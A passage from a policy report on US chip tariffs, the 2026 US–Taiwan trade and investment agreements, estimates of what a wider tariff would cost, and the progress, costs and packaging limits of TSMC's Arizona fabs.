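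The current American share is much lower, probably below 10 percent. TSMC originally announced a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month for its first Arizona fab. At that rate, the fab would make 240,000 wafers a year, about 6 percent of the 3.8 million advanced wafers that Epoch AI estimates the world produced in 2025. Intel's new Arizona fab adds to that, but it only began large-volume production at the end of 2025.

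Reaching 20 percent by 2030 is possible but optimistic. In the forecast that Tung cites, Taiwan has 61 percent of capacity at 6 nanometers and below in 2029. The United States would need about half of the rest, more than South Korea, Japan and China combined. TSMC's second fab should help from 2027, and Samsung's Texas fab could add more if it finds enough customers.

The result will also depend on which chips are counted. TSMC's 4-nanometer process was close to its newest when the Commerce Department made its plans, but it will be several generations old by 2030. The United States could make a fifth of the world's chips at 4 nanometers and below by then and still make very few of the newest ones.

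## Chip tariffs and the 2026 US–Taiwan investment agreement

Subsidies make it cheaper to build a fab in the United States, but they give Nvidia and Apple little reason to buy chips made there. A tariff on foreign chips would give them a reason. The Trump administration has so far imposed only a very narrow tariff, but it has threatened a much broader one since 2025 and used that threat to negotiate an investment agreement with Taiwan.

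### How a Section 232 tariff works

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department investigates first and has 270 days to report. If it finds a threat, the president has 90 days to decide how to respond and can impose a tariff without a vote in Congress. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps* describes how the Trump administration has used the law for products from cars to copper.

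The Commerce Department opened its chip investigation in April 2025 and sent President Trump its report that December. The department found that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of those it needs. It recommended two phases of tariffs. The government would first tax a few advanced chips while it negotiated with other countries, then put a "significant" tariff on chips in general, with better terms for companies that invest in American production.

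Trump adopted this plan on January 14, 2026, in the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), published in the Federal Register. The law allows the president to take other steps if negotiations produce no effective agreement within 180 days, a period that ended in mid-July.

### The tariff on two kinds of chip

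The first-phase tariff is 25 percent of a product's import value. It applies to three customs categories of computers and computer parts, but only to products containing a processor whose specifications fall within one of two ranges.

| Processing performance | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Main chip affected |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000–17,500 | 4,500–5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| 20,800–21,100 | 5,800–6,200 | AMD MI325X |

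The performance score, which comes from American export controls, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Its memory moves 4,800 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips move about 8,000 gigabytes a second, which puts them above both bands, while the older H100 is below both. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* lists the H200 and MI325X as covered chips.

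The bands make more sense as a way to tax sales to China. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so the government can tax them as imports if they pass through the United States on the way to China. Importers can normally reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules this out. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, by the law firm White & Case, also describes the measure as aimed at chips that are not for use in the United States.

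Chips for use in America are mostly exempt. The proclamation lists exceptions for data centers, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector, and the commerce secretary can add more. The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, noted that the vague wording could exempt a large share of imports.

*Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that computer processing units worth $143.2 billion entered the United States almost entirely free of the tariff in the first half of 2026. A 25 percent duty on all of them would have cost $35.8 billion. Hsiao attributes this to the data-center exception, but the tariff's narrow bands probably mattered as much, since most new accelerators fall outside them. Ending the exception would therefore change little unless the government also widened the bands.

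Data centers pay some tariffs indirectly, through the steel, aluminum and copper in their buildings and electrical equipment. In April 2026 the administration excluded accelerator cards and server racks from its metal tariffs, according to *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

### The January agreement

On January 15, a day after the proclamation, the United States and Taiwan signed a memorandum of understanding through their unofficial embassies, because they have no formal diplomatic relations. The law firm Thompson Hine noted that the governments did not release the text at the time. Most of what is known about it comes from a U.S. Department of Commerce fact sheet, *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*.

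| Term | Who has to act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least $250 billion of investment in the United States | Taiwanese companies | A pledge, with no deadline in the fact sheet |
| At least $250 billion of credit guarantees | Taiwan's government | A government promise |
| General tariff of at most 15% on Taiwanese goods | United States | Original tariff struck down, replacement at 10% |
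| Tariffs of at most 15% on auto parts and wood products | United States | Gradually in force since May |
| Duty-free quota for chips | United States | No effect until there is a wider chip tariff |

The investment is the least binding part, because Taiwan's government can encourage companies to invest abroad but did not sign on their behalf. A later summary from the Office of the US Trade Representative, *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, uses "contemplates" for the company investments and "confirms" for the American promise of better treatment on chip tariffs. Even that promise is fairly weak, because a memorandum is neither a treaty nor a statute, and the president could change the tariff rates again.

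With a credit guarantee, the Taiwanese government promises to repay a lender if the borrower can't, which costs nothing unless a company defaults. The guarantees should support additional investment, according to the fact sheet, but the two figures would add up to $500 billion of factories only if companies borrowed the whole $250 billion and counted none of it toward the first pledge. TSMC has plenty of cash, so the guarantees are more useful to its smaller suppliers.

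The Commerce Department calls the $250 billion "new", but it is unclear how much of it is. TSMC had already promised $165 billion for Arizona before the agreement, including $100 billion announced in March 2025, and in July 2026 it raised the total to $265 billion. If the March 2025 money counts toward the pledge, only $150 billion was new in January, and TSMC's July announcement covered two thirds of that. If only later announcements count, companies still had to commit another $150 billion after July. The pledge is about four times TSMC's worldwide investment budget for 2026 and has no deadline, so the spending could be spread over many years.

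In return, the general American tariff on Taiwanese goods fell from 20 to 15 percent, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The cut mattered most to makers of machinery and other traditional goods. Chips and computer equipment, which make up more than 70 percent of Taiwan's exports to the United States, had been exempt from that tariff, so their makers cared more about what would happen under Section 232.

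### The duty-free quota

A Taiwanese company building new chip capacity in the United States may import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity free of Section 232 duties during an approved construction period, and 1.5 times the new capacity after completion. If the quota is annual, a company building a fab for 100,000 wafers a year could import up to 250,000 wafers a year duty-free during construction and 150,000 a year afterward.

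| Wafers a year | During construction | After completion |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-free imports | 250,000 | 150,000 |
| Made in the new American fab | 0 | 100,000 |
| Total free of duty | 250,000 | 250,000 |

The total stays the same, so the company has to replace 100,000 imported wafers with American ones. If the approved period ends before the fab works properly, the company could lose that part of its quota with nothing to replace it. Unlike the investment pledge, this risk gives the company a reason to finish on time.

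If the company sends 300,000 wafers' worth of chips to the United States in a year during construction, it owes duty on 50,000 of them. According to the fact sheet, these will be charged a lower rate, which it doesn't specify. At the full 25 percent, the duty would be $231 million a year, using Epoch AI's estimate of $18,500 for a 4-nanometer wafer.

The quota itself would be worth much more. Without it, a 25 percent duty on 250,000 wafers would cost about $1.2 billion a year. Judging by TSMC's costs and planned capacity in Arizona, a fab for 100,000 wafers a year might cost $9 billion, and the 35 percent tax credit would be worth about $3.2 billion. Three years of duty-free imports would be worth slightly more than the tax credit, if the company sold that many wafers in America and the duty applied to the wafer price.

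Import duty depends on the value of the goods that cross the border, and finished AI accelerators are worth far more than the wafer they come from. One wafer of Blackwell dies makes about 25 accelerators, which might sell for $900,000 in total. A 25 percent duty would be about $225,000 on the accelerators, compared with $4,600 on the bare wafer. The rules also need to specify whether the quota covers chips inside servers and who can use it. TSMC makes the chips, but its customers or their server makers usually import them, so TSMC would need a way to transfer its quota to them.

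Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said in January that the final rates and quotas were not yet settled, Focus Taiwan reported. If the quota covered chips in servers, it could protect most AI hardware. A fab making 240,000 wafers a year, the capacity originally planned for TSMC's first Arizona fab, would bring a quota of 600,000 wafers during construction. The four big American accelerator designers used about 380,000 advanced wafers in 2025. But their needs are growing fast, and Apple and other customers would also want part of the quota.

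### The February agreement and the Supreme Court

In February 2026 the two sides signed a broader Agreement on Reciprocal Trade. Taiwan agreed to cut or remove 99 percent of its tariff barriers, accept cars built to American safety standards, and open its market further to American beef, pork and other farm products. It also plans to help increase purchases from the United States between 2025 and 2029, including $44.4 billion of gas and oil, $15.2 billion of aircraft and engines, and $25.2 billion of power equipment and other machinery. The gas may be the most useful part for Taiwan's fabs, which run largely on imported fuel.

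The United States agreed to set its total tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent, or at its normal tariff where that is higher. The total tariff on a product with a normal tariff of 4 percent would be 15 percent, not 19.

The agreement has to go to Taiwan's legislature, where opposition parties have a majority. Baker McKenzie wrote that the January deal also needed the legislature's review. In a statement on November 26, Taiwan's Cabinet said both had been signed but did not mention a vote, according to 台灣好新聞's *美公布「結構性產能過剩」301條款調查結果* (2026).

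Later in February, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs did not authorize them, so the 15 percent rate lost its legal basis within weeks of the signing. The Cabinet said the ruling did not affect Section 232 tariffs or the January memorandum, which matter most to the chip industry.

The administration replaced the lost tariffs with duties under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against unreasonable foreign practices that burden American commerce. The Trade Representative must investigate the practices first. From March 2026, the Trade Representative conducted separate investigations into countries' failure to ban goods made with forced labor and into excess manufacturing capacity.

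The forced-labor case ended in July with tariffs on 60 economies, including 10 percent on some Taiwanese goods (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty*, 2026). Taiwan got exemptions for 2,231 products. Cheng warned the next day that the rate was not final, because it depended on the second case (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final*, 2026).

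USTR (2026) announced that the Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, ruled against 14 economies in the excess-capacity case on November 25. The proposed rate for Taiwan is 15 percent, including the normal tariff and the forced-labor duty, so the new tariff would raise the total by about 5 points at most. The European Union, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland would face the same rate, and Vietnam up to 35 percent, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). Public comments close on January 5, 2027, and hearings start on January 25.

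The United States might apply a fallback tariff of 25 percent to all products from Taiwan or South Korea if it is dissatisfied with that country's commitments. This is the 25 percent rate that some reports give for the two countries. Taiwan's Cabinet says it is confident that Taiwan's rate will stay at 15 percent.

The proposed 15 percent duties would not apply to semiconductors, other goods under Section 232 or IT devices, even though the American notice singles out South Korea's memory industry as too concentrated, according to 안 (2026), a reporter for South Korea's Electronic Times. For Taiwan, the duties would fall on the traditional industrial and farm goods that make up a little over a fifth of its exports to the United States. Tariffs on accelerators and servers still depend on what Washington does under Section 232.

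### The delayed second phase

The proclamation required the commerce secretary to report on the market for data-center chips by July 1, 2026, so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) says the report had not been published by August 27. Data-center developers were therefore planning as if the exception would last.

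According to The Korea Times (*Lutnick*, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on September 2 that the administration was preparing a "targeted" tariff on semiconductors. Companies that produced in the United States would not pay it, and those that did not build there should expect to. Lutnick compared the approach to the administration's drug tariffs but did not announce a rate or a date.

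The government still had not introduced the tariff in late November, according to Taiwan's Cabinet. On December 4 Trump attended the groundbreaking for TSMC's expansion in Arizona. Then, at a defense conference in California, he threatened foreign companies with tariffs of 100, 200 or 300 percent, depending on the industry, if they would not build in America. Trump said the tariffs would end once a company's American factory started production, according to 愛傳媒's *川普再祭300％關稅威脅！不赴美設廠就課重稅 韓國半導體業首當其衝* (2026). Under the quota, by contrast, companies would get relief as soon as they started building.

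### What a wider tariff would cost

The most widely cited estimate comes from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, which would pay much of the tariff. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) assumes that the second phase ends the data-center exception and taxes both chips and servers at 25 percent.

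CCIA first works out how much this would add to the cost of a data center. Computing equipment makes up 78 percent of data-center spending, and CCIA assumes that the United States imports 80 percent of it. The added cost is therefore

0.78 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 15.6 percent.

Planned spending for 2026–2030 is about $2.25 trillion, based on a McKinsey forecast, so companies would pay $351 billion in duties over five years, or $70 billion a year, if they changed nothing. Hsiao's import figure gives nearly the same result. Imports of $143.2 billion in half a year come to about $286 billion a year, and a quarter of that is $72 billion.

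The second step is weaker. CCIA assumes how much construction companies would cancel, move abroad or delay beyond 2030:

| Type of builder | Share of spending | Assumed loss | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies using their own cash | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Developers and AI companies that borrow | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Others | 10% | 20% | 2% |

Lost spending totals 20 percent of planned spending, or $450 billion over five years. CCIA assumes that each dollar of lost spending reduces GDP by about a dollar, so it estimates a GDP loss of $90 billion a year.

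More than half of this loss depends on the 40 percent assumption for companies that borrow. CCIA defends it by noting that a 15.6 percent cost increase would wipe out most of these developers' expected profit, but it doesn't derive the number from past tariffs or cancellations. With 20 percent instead, the annual loss would be $63 billion. CCIA also leaves out the duty-free quota for Taiwanese companies and assumes buyers pay the whole tariff. Nvidia's gross margin is around 75 percent, so the company could absorb part of the tariff.

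CCIA's estimate depends heavily on the tariff's design. In its milder scenarios, the estimate falls to $45 billion a year with a 10 percent tariff, $36 billion with a 25 percent tariff that exempts servers, and $16 billion with a 10 percent tariff that exempts servers.

A tariff might not reduce the world's computing power much as long as memory and packaging limit how many accelerators can be made. If American buyers ordered fewer, companies would install some of the others in Canada, Europe or the Gulf instead. That would still be a loss for a government that wants AI data centers at home.

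Two think tanks have made other estimates.

*Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), estimates that a 25 percent tariff on all imported chips would lower US GDP growth by 0.19 percentage points in the first year and 0.60 in the tenth. The estimates are 0.06 and 0.17 for a 10 percent tariff, and 0.40 and 1.94 for a 50 percent tariff. For the 25 percent tariff, ITIF assumes that a 22.6 percent price increase (the new tariff minus the existing average) would cut purchases by 26 percent, or $12.5 billion. That cut equals 3.2 percent of ITIF's figure for the US stock of computing and communications equipment, and ITIF assumes that GDP falls 0.06 percent for each 1 percent of equipment lost.

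ITIF's result looks much too high. The first-year loss comes to about $58 billion, more than the $48.1 billion of chips the tariff would apply to. The likely problem is that ITIF puts the stock of equipment at only $396 billion, even though in the same paper ITIF expects five cloud companies to invest $1 trillion by 2027. The same drop in purchases would be a much smaller percentage of a larger stock. On the other hand, ITIF counts only chips imported on their own, and most AI processors arrive inside other equipment.

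CSIS's *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout*, published in August 2025 just after Trump proposed a 100 percent chip tariff, warned that such a tariff could raise the cost of AI servers by as much as 75 percent. It estimated that current and proposed tariffs together would cost $75–100 billion over five years, less than a third of CCIA's estimate for a tariff of only 25 percent. Planned spending on data centers has grown since then, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

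CCIA's figure of $70 billion a year is the most useful of these numbers because import data support it. However, this is a payment to the government, so not all of it would be a loss to the economy.

### Tariffs as a lever

A tariff can bring customers to an American fab, which a grant cannot do. Samsung's Texas fab and Intel's foundry business need orders more than buildings, and a 25 percent duty on chips from Taiwan would make their prices more attractive. A tariff also raises money. A quota tied to capacity rewards companies for what they build, and the threat of tariffs alone may have helped produce the January agreement at almost no cost to American buyers.

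Timing is a serious problem for this argument because most buyers would have to pay the tariff until enough American fabs open. ITIF would rather extend the 35 percent tax credit through 2030, which would encourage companies to build the same factories without raising chip prices.

A badly designed tariff could hurt American fabs. The Section 232 investigation covers chipmaking machines as well as chips, and a duty on ASML's lithography machines would cancel part of the subsidy for buying them. Dies made in Phoenix and packaged in Taiwan could also face duty on their return. CCIA assumes that the government would avoid taxing these chips twice, but the rules would need a provision for this.

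Trade data don't settle whether tariffs bring production to the United States. Imports of AI-related products have grown 73 percent since 2023, while other imports have grown only 3 percent, according to research by the Federal Reserve economist Michael Waugh reported by Fortune (2026). That growth shows strong demand, but it is little evidence about the effect of tariffs on AI chips, since hardly anyone has paid them. Chinese analysts quoted in the state newspaper Global Times argue that tariffs alone won't reshape such a global industry (Ma, 2026, *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism*). China has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but ITIF reaches a similar one.

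The clearest setback so far is at Solidigm, an American subsidiary of SK Hynix that makes flash memory for storage. It has scrapped plans for two plants in New York worth about $45 billion, according to Lee (2026) in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*. SK Hynix says only that it has no settled plan. It had hoped to pay for the plants partly with sales from an expanded factory in Dalian, China, but the US government has not granted export licenses for American equipment there. The threat of tariffs did not save the project, because US export controls had cut off part of its funding.

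Companies also need to know what tariffs they will pay. A tariff that started low and rose on published dates, as American fabs opened, would give chip designers time to move their orders. A threatened 300 percent tariff with no date or product list is much harder to plan for, and it becomes less believable each time the government lets a deadline pass.

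## TSMC's factories in Arizona

TSMC has received a larger CHIPS Act grant than any other foreign company, and a duty-free quota tied to new American fabs would help it more than most companies. Its campus on the northern edge of Phoenix is therefore the best place to see what American policy has achieved so far. One fab there makes chips in volume, a second should do so in 2027, and most of the rest is still planned or in early construction.

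### From $12 billion to $265 billion

TSMC announced the project in May 2020 as a single fab that would cost $12 billion over nine years. It has raised the total four times since.

| Announced | Total | What TSMC added |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | One fab, for 5-nanometer chips |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | A second fab, for 3-nanometer chips |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | A third fab, for 2-nanometer or newer chips |
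| March 2025 | $165 billion | Three fabs, two packaging plants and a research center |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | At least four more plants, including packaging |

Part of the increase comes from higher costs per fab. The original fab was supposed to cost $12 billion, while the first three now average nearly $22 billion. On its July 2026 earnings call, TSMC said the latest $100 billion would pay for "four or more" plants, or up to $25 billion each. Those would bring the campus to 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment*.

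TSMC's planned investment in Arizona totals $265 billion, though some reports wrongly give $365 billion. On December 4, 2026, at the groundbreaking for the fifth fab, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, spoke of an additional $100 billion, and President Trump said this brought the total to $365 billion. Fox Business called it a surprise investment (Stimson (2026), in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*). TSMC then told reporters that its investment "remains US$265 billion", according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). Wei meant the $100 billion from July, which Trump counted a second time, as IT之家's *台积电回应“对美投资追加1000亿美元* (2026) explains.

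The White House stood by the $365 billion figure when Reuters asked about it and repeated it in a press release the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026). TSMC's figure is more reliable because TSMC would have to spend the money and answer to its shareholders for it.

TSMC has set no end date for its plan to invest $265 billion in Arizona. Two analysts asked on the July call when TSMC would spend the latest $100 billion, and Wei said the schedule would depend on the market and on customers. Taiwan's government has approved $44 billion of investment in the Arizona subsidiary so far. If TSMC invested the equivalent of a third of its 2026 investment budget in Arizona every year, the remaining $221 billion would take almost 11 years. A bigger budget would shorten that, but some of these plants, if they open at all, will surely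 open in the second half of the 2030s.

Job forecasts vary even more than the investment totals. TSMC employs 3,500 people in Arizona, according to the Associated Press' *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* (2026), which also cites a White House forecast of 10,000 direct jobs. Wei expects 18,000 jobs at TSMC itself. In its press release, the White House promises more than 100,000 direct jobs, which makes sense only if that figure includes many temporary construction jobs.

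### Five fabs at different stages

| Fab | Process | Stage in early December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | N4 | Making chips | Since late 2024 |
| Second | N3 | Building complete, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | N2 and A16 | Under construction | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth | N2 and A16 | Early construction | No date |
| Fifth | Probably A14 | Ground broken on December 4 | No date |

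GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives most of these stages and dates. The third-quarter date for the second fab comes from 张's transcript of TSMC's October call. In January, TSMC had given the date only as the second half of 2027, according to call remarks posted on SemiWiki.

The third fab could open well before 2030. TSMC plans to start moving machines into it in September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). At the second fab, the company is allowing about 9 to 12 months between the first machines and volume production. The same interval would put the third fab's first volume output in the second half of 2028. TSMC may be allowing extra time because N2 is newer and harder to make than N3. An early start could also conflict with Taiwan's N-2 rule, depending on how officials count generations.

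Trump said the fifth fab would be the first anywhere to make 1.4-nanometer chips, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says TSMC’s Planned Arizona Investment Will Reach $365 Billion* (2026). That is very unlikely, because TSMC plans to start volume production of its 1.4-nanometer process, A14, in Taiwan in 2028. The first Phoenix fab took about 43 months from groundbreaking to volume production. At that pace the fifth would open in mid-2030, and even at the speed of a fast project in Taiwan, it would open in 2029. In its statement, TSMC lists A14 among the processes for Phoenix without naming a fab or a year.

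TSMC has room to build much more in Phoenix. It bought a second large site near its first, and the two now cover 2,000 acres, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026).

### From an empty building to a working fab

TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona fab in 2025, about two years before production was planned to start. The gap is long because most of the work of making a fab takes place inside the building.

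Contractors install a cleanroom, where filters remove nearly all dust from the air, and lay pipes for gases, chemicals, exhaust and very pure water. Then they move in hundreds of machines, and pipefitters and electricians connect each one. An EUV lithography machine arrives in dozens of crates and takes months to assemble. Engineers adjust every machine until it matches the results of the equivalent machine in Taiwan, because a small difference at one step can ruin chips many steps later.

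After that, engineers run test wafers through the whole process and trace the causes of defects. A full run takes about three months, so they also test short sequences of steps separately. They put finished chips under heat and high voltage to find out how soon they fail. Customers must also check that their designs work when made on the new line. GeekRadar reports that AMD has done this in Phoenix for its fifth-generation EPYC server processors. AMD plans to make the sixth generation there on the 2-nanometer process but has announced no date.

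### Why the first fab was late

In 2020 TSMC planned to start production in Arizona in 2024. In July 2023 its chairman at the time, Mark Liu, moved the date to 2025, saying there were too few workers there with the skills to install equipment in an advanced fab. TSMC sent technicians from Taiwan to help. The fab reached volume production in the last quarter of 2024, within the original target year.

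The dates support Liu's explanation. TSMC broke ground in April 2021 and celebrated the arrival of the first machines 20 months later, in December 2022 (TSMC, 2022), which is a normal pace for a building. Volume production took about another two years, roughly twice as long as TSMC now plans for the same step at the second fab.

A dispute with construction unions over Taiwanese workers lasted until December 2023. Permits and regulations were also a problem. In January 2025 Wei said that every step in Arizona needed a permit and that building there took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. Local rules did not cover much of what an advanced fab does, so TSMC paid experts $35 million to help write about 18,000 rules.

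TSMC also had trouble finding suppliers. Few companies in Phoenix could deliver chemicals that were pure enough, and Wei said the chemicals cost five times as much as in Taiwan. TSMC found it cheaper to ship sulfuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and truck it to Phoenix. Several Taiwanese chemical companies postponed plants they had planned in Arizona because construction was so expensive and one fab would not buy enough. More fabs should solve much of this problem, and the Associated Press reports that the campus has since drawn suppliers and other chip companies to the area.

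The table compares the two Phoenix fabs with two that TSMC built in Asia.

| Fab | Start of construction | Volume production | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first 5-nanometer fab | January 2018 | Second quarter of 2020 | About 28 months |
| Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | April 2022 | December 2024 | About 32 months |
| Phoenix, first fab | April 2021 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | About 43 months |
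| Phoenix, second fab | By December 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | At least 55 months |

The first Phoenix fab took about 50% longer to build than the one in Tainan, not twice as long as Wei described. Exyte, a German company that builds fabs, has given figures closer to Wei's account, with an average of 38 months in the United States and 19 in Taiwan. The pandemic slowed work in Phoenix in 2021 and 2022, while the Tainan fab was nearly finished before the pandemic began.

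The second fab's 55 months are weaker evidence of how long construction takes in the United States, because TSMC changed the schedule along the way. It originally planned to open the fab in 2026, then in early 2024 postponed the opening to 2027 or 2028, and later sped up again because of AI demand.

### Yield

The evidence so far suggests that American workers can match Taiwanese yields, which many people in the industry doubted before the first fab opened. Rick Cassidy, who ran TSMC's American business, said in October 2024 that early yields in Phoenix were about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. In January 2025, TSMC and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, both said yields were comparable to those in Taiwan.

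These statements all come from people with a stake in the project, and TSMC does not publish yields. But customers would notice quickly if the chips were worse, and Apple, AMD and Nvidia have all backed the expansion.

N4 was also an easy test because it belongs to the 5-nanometer family, which TSMC had been making in Taiwan since 2020. Engineers had more than four years to remove defects before TSMC copied the process in Phoenix. N3 will be almost as mature when the second fab opens. Fabs that start on N2 or A14 two or three years after Taiwan will have less experience to draw on, and their yields could well be lower than Taiwan's at first.

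### How many wafers

TSMC has not published the first fab's current output. In 2020 it planned to make 20,000 wafers a month there. In 2022 it said the first two fabs together would make over 600,000 wafers a year, or about 50,000 a month. If the first fab still accounts for 20,000, the second will make about 30,000.

| | Wafers a year | Share of TSMC's total capacity, 2024 | Share of world supply of advanced wafers, 2025 |
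|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 240,000 | 1.4% | 6% |
| First and second fabs | 600,000 | 3.5% | 16% |

TSMC's total capacity was about 17 million wafers in 2024, but most of that is for older processes. The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 million advanced wafers, which is more relevant to AI. The column overstates the second fab's future share, because supply is growing everywhere. If world supply of advanced wafers rises 20 percent a year, it will reach about 6.6 million in 2028, and the two Phoenix fabs will account for 9 percent of it.

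Much of the first fab's output is not for AI. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, for products including iPhones, iPads and watches, according to GeekRadar. At the defect rate assumed earlier, a wafer yields about 580 working dies of 100 square millimeters, so 100 million chips of that size would take about 14,500 wafers a month. Chips averaging half that size would take about 6,600. Apple would then use between a third and nearly three quarters of the planned capacity, which fits its description of itself as TSMC Arizona's largest customer.

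That leaves between 5,500 and 13,400 wafers a month for Nvidia, AMD and everyone else. If Nvidia gets 5,000 a month, it can make enough dies for about 1.5 million Blackwell accelerators a year. This is a useful amount, though Nvidia used at least four times as many advanced wafers in 2025.

The later fabs matter more because TSMC wants Phoenix to become a "gigafab cluster" on the scale of its largest sites in Taiwan. In April 2025, when TSMC planned to invest $165 billion, Wei said Arizona would eventually have about 30 percent of the company's capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips. The July expansion may raise that share, but TSMC is also building 13 plants in Taiwan.

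### What Arizona costs TSMC

The $6.6 billion grant in TSMC's CHIPS Act award matters more than the $5 billion in loans, because TSMC has so much cash that the loans only save it some interest. The 48D tax credit is worth far more than either.

Customers pay some of the remaining extra cost. Wei said in October that TSMC's prices vary with the place of production and the technology, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*. He gave no numbers, but Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost AMD between 5 and 20 percent more than the same chips from Taiwan. If TechInsights is right that wafers cost less than 10 percent more to make in Arizona, TSMC could recover most or all of the difference through its prices.

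The premium for American wafers is small relative to the price of an AI accelerator. The processor dies in a Blackwell accelerator cost about $740 at Taiwanese prices, so a premium of 5 to 20 percent adds $37 to $148 to a product that sells for at least $33,000. A phone processor costs about $32 to make, so a 20 percent premium would add more than $6, a significant increase for a phone maker. AI companies are therefore the natural customers for the more expensive American wafers.

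TSMC also reports how much its foreign fabs reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. Each percentage point of margin is worth more money every year because revenue is growing fast. Revenue was $122 billion in 2025 (TSMC, 2026). According to *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026), it is on course to grow 44 percent in 2026.

| Period | Annual revenue | Effect of foreign fabs on gross margin | In dollars |
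|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (forecast that October) | $122 billion | 1–2 points | $1.2–2.4 billion |
| 2026 | $176 billion | Nearly 2 points | About $3.5 billion |
| Next several years, early stages, at 2026 revenue | $176 billion | 2–3 points | $3.5–5.3 billion |
| Next several years, later stages, at 2026 revenue | $176 billion | 3–4 points | $5.3–7.0 billion |

The 2025 forecast comes from Taiwan News, and the ranges for the next several years come from TSMC's July call. At the 2026 rate, the whole CHIPS Act grant would cover less than two years of the lost margin. Still, TSMC can easily afford the loss. Introducing the 2-nanometer process in Taiwan should take another 2 to 3 points off the margin in 2026 (TSMC (2026)), so a new process costs the company more than all its foreign fabs do.

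Arizona accounts for only part of the $3.5 billion reduction in TSMC's gross profit. At $18,500 a wafer, the first fab's full output would bring in about $4.4 billion a year. If that fab alone caused the whole reduction, TSMC would be selling its chips for less than they cost to make, but Chen reports that the fab already contributes to profits. Fabs in Japan and early costs at unfinished sites probably explain much of the rest.

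### The packaging gap

Nvidia's Blackwell is the main AI accelerator whose dies are made in Phoenix. Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Blackwell wafer from the fab in October 2025. The Blackwell dies have to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. Apple's phone chips and AMD's server processors don't need CoWoS, so other companies can package them elsewhere.

Most of the newest accelerators use 3-nanometer processes, so TSMC cannot make their dies in Phoenix until its second fab there starts production. As Nvidia moves its sales from Blackwell to Rubin, the first fab will become less important for AI unless older accelerators keep selling.

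Shipping dies to Taiwan for packaging is cheap, because a wafer weighs about 125 grams and the dies on it are worth thousands of dollars. The trip also adds little time to a production process that lasts months. But a blockade or earthquake that stopped packaging in Taiwan would also stop production of these accelerators, even if the Phoenix fab kept running normally.

Dies made in Arizona also wait for the same packaging capacity as those from Taiwanese fabs. Wei said in July that this capacity was so tight it was limiting customers' growth, and that he would welcome a rival packaging method from Intel if it handled some of the demand.

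TSMC began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. It plans at least one more but has not said when either will open or which chips they will package. The first plant seems likely to open in 2028 or 2029, since two years from the start of work would be fast and TSMC's first Arizona fab took three and a half. TSMC also has an agreement with Amkor, an American company building a packaging plant nearby.

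The packaging plants will have to be large. To package 1.5 million Blackwell accelerators a year, TSMC needs about 9,000 CoWoS wafers a month. If it used all 30,000 of the second fab's monthly wafers for dies of the same size, it would need about 54,000 CoWoS wafers a month, more than half of the capacity that analysts expect worldwide at the end of 2026. The memory would still come from abroad, mostly from South Korea, until American plants can supply it.

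### A possible site in Texas

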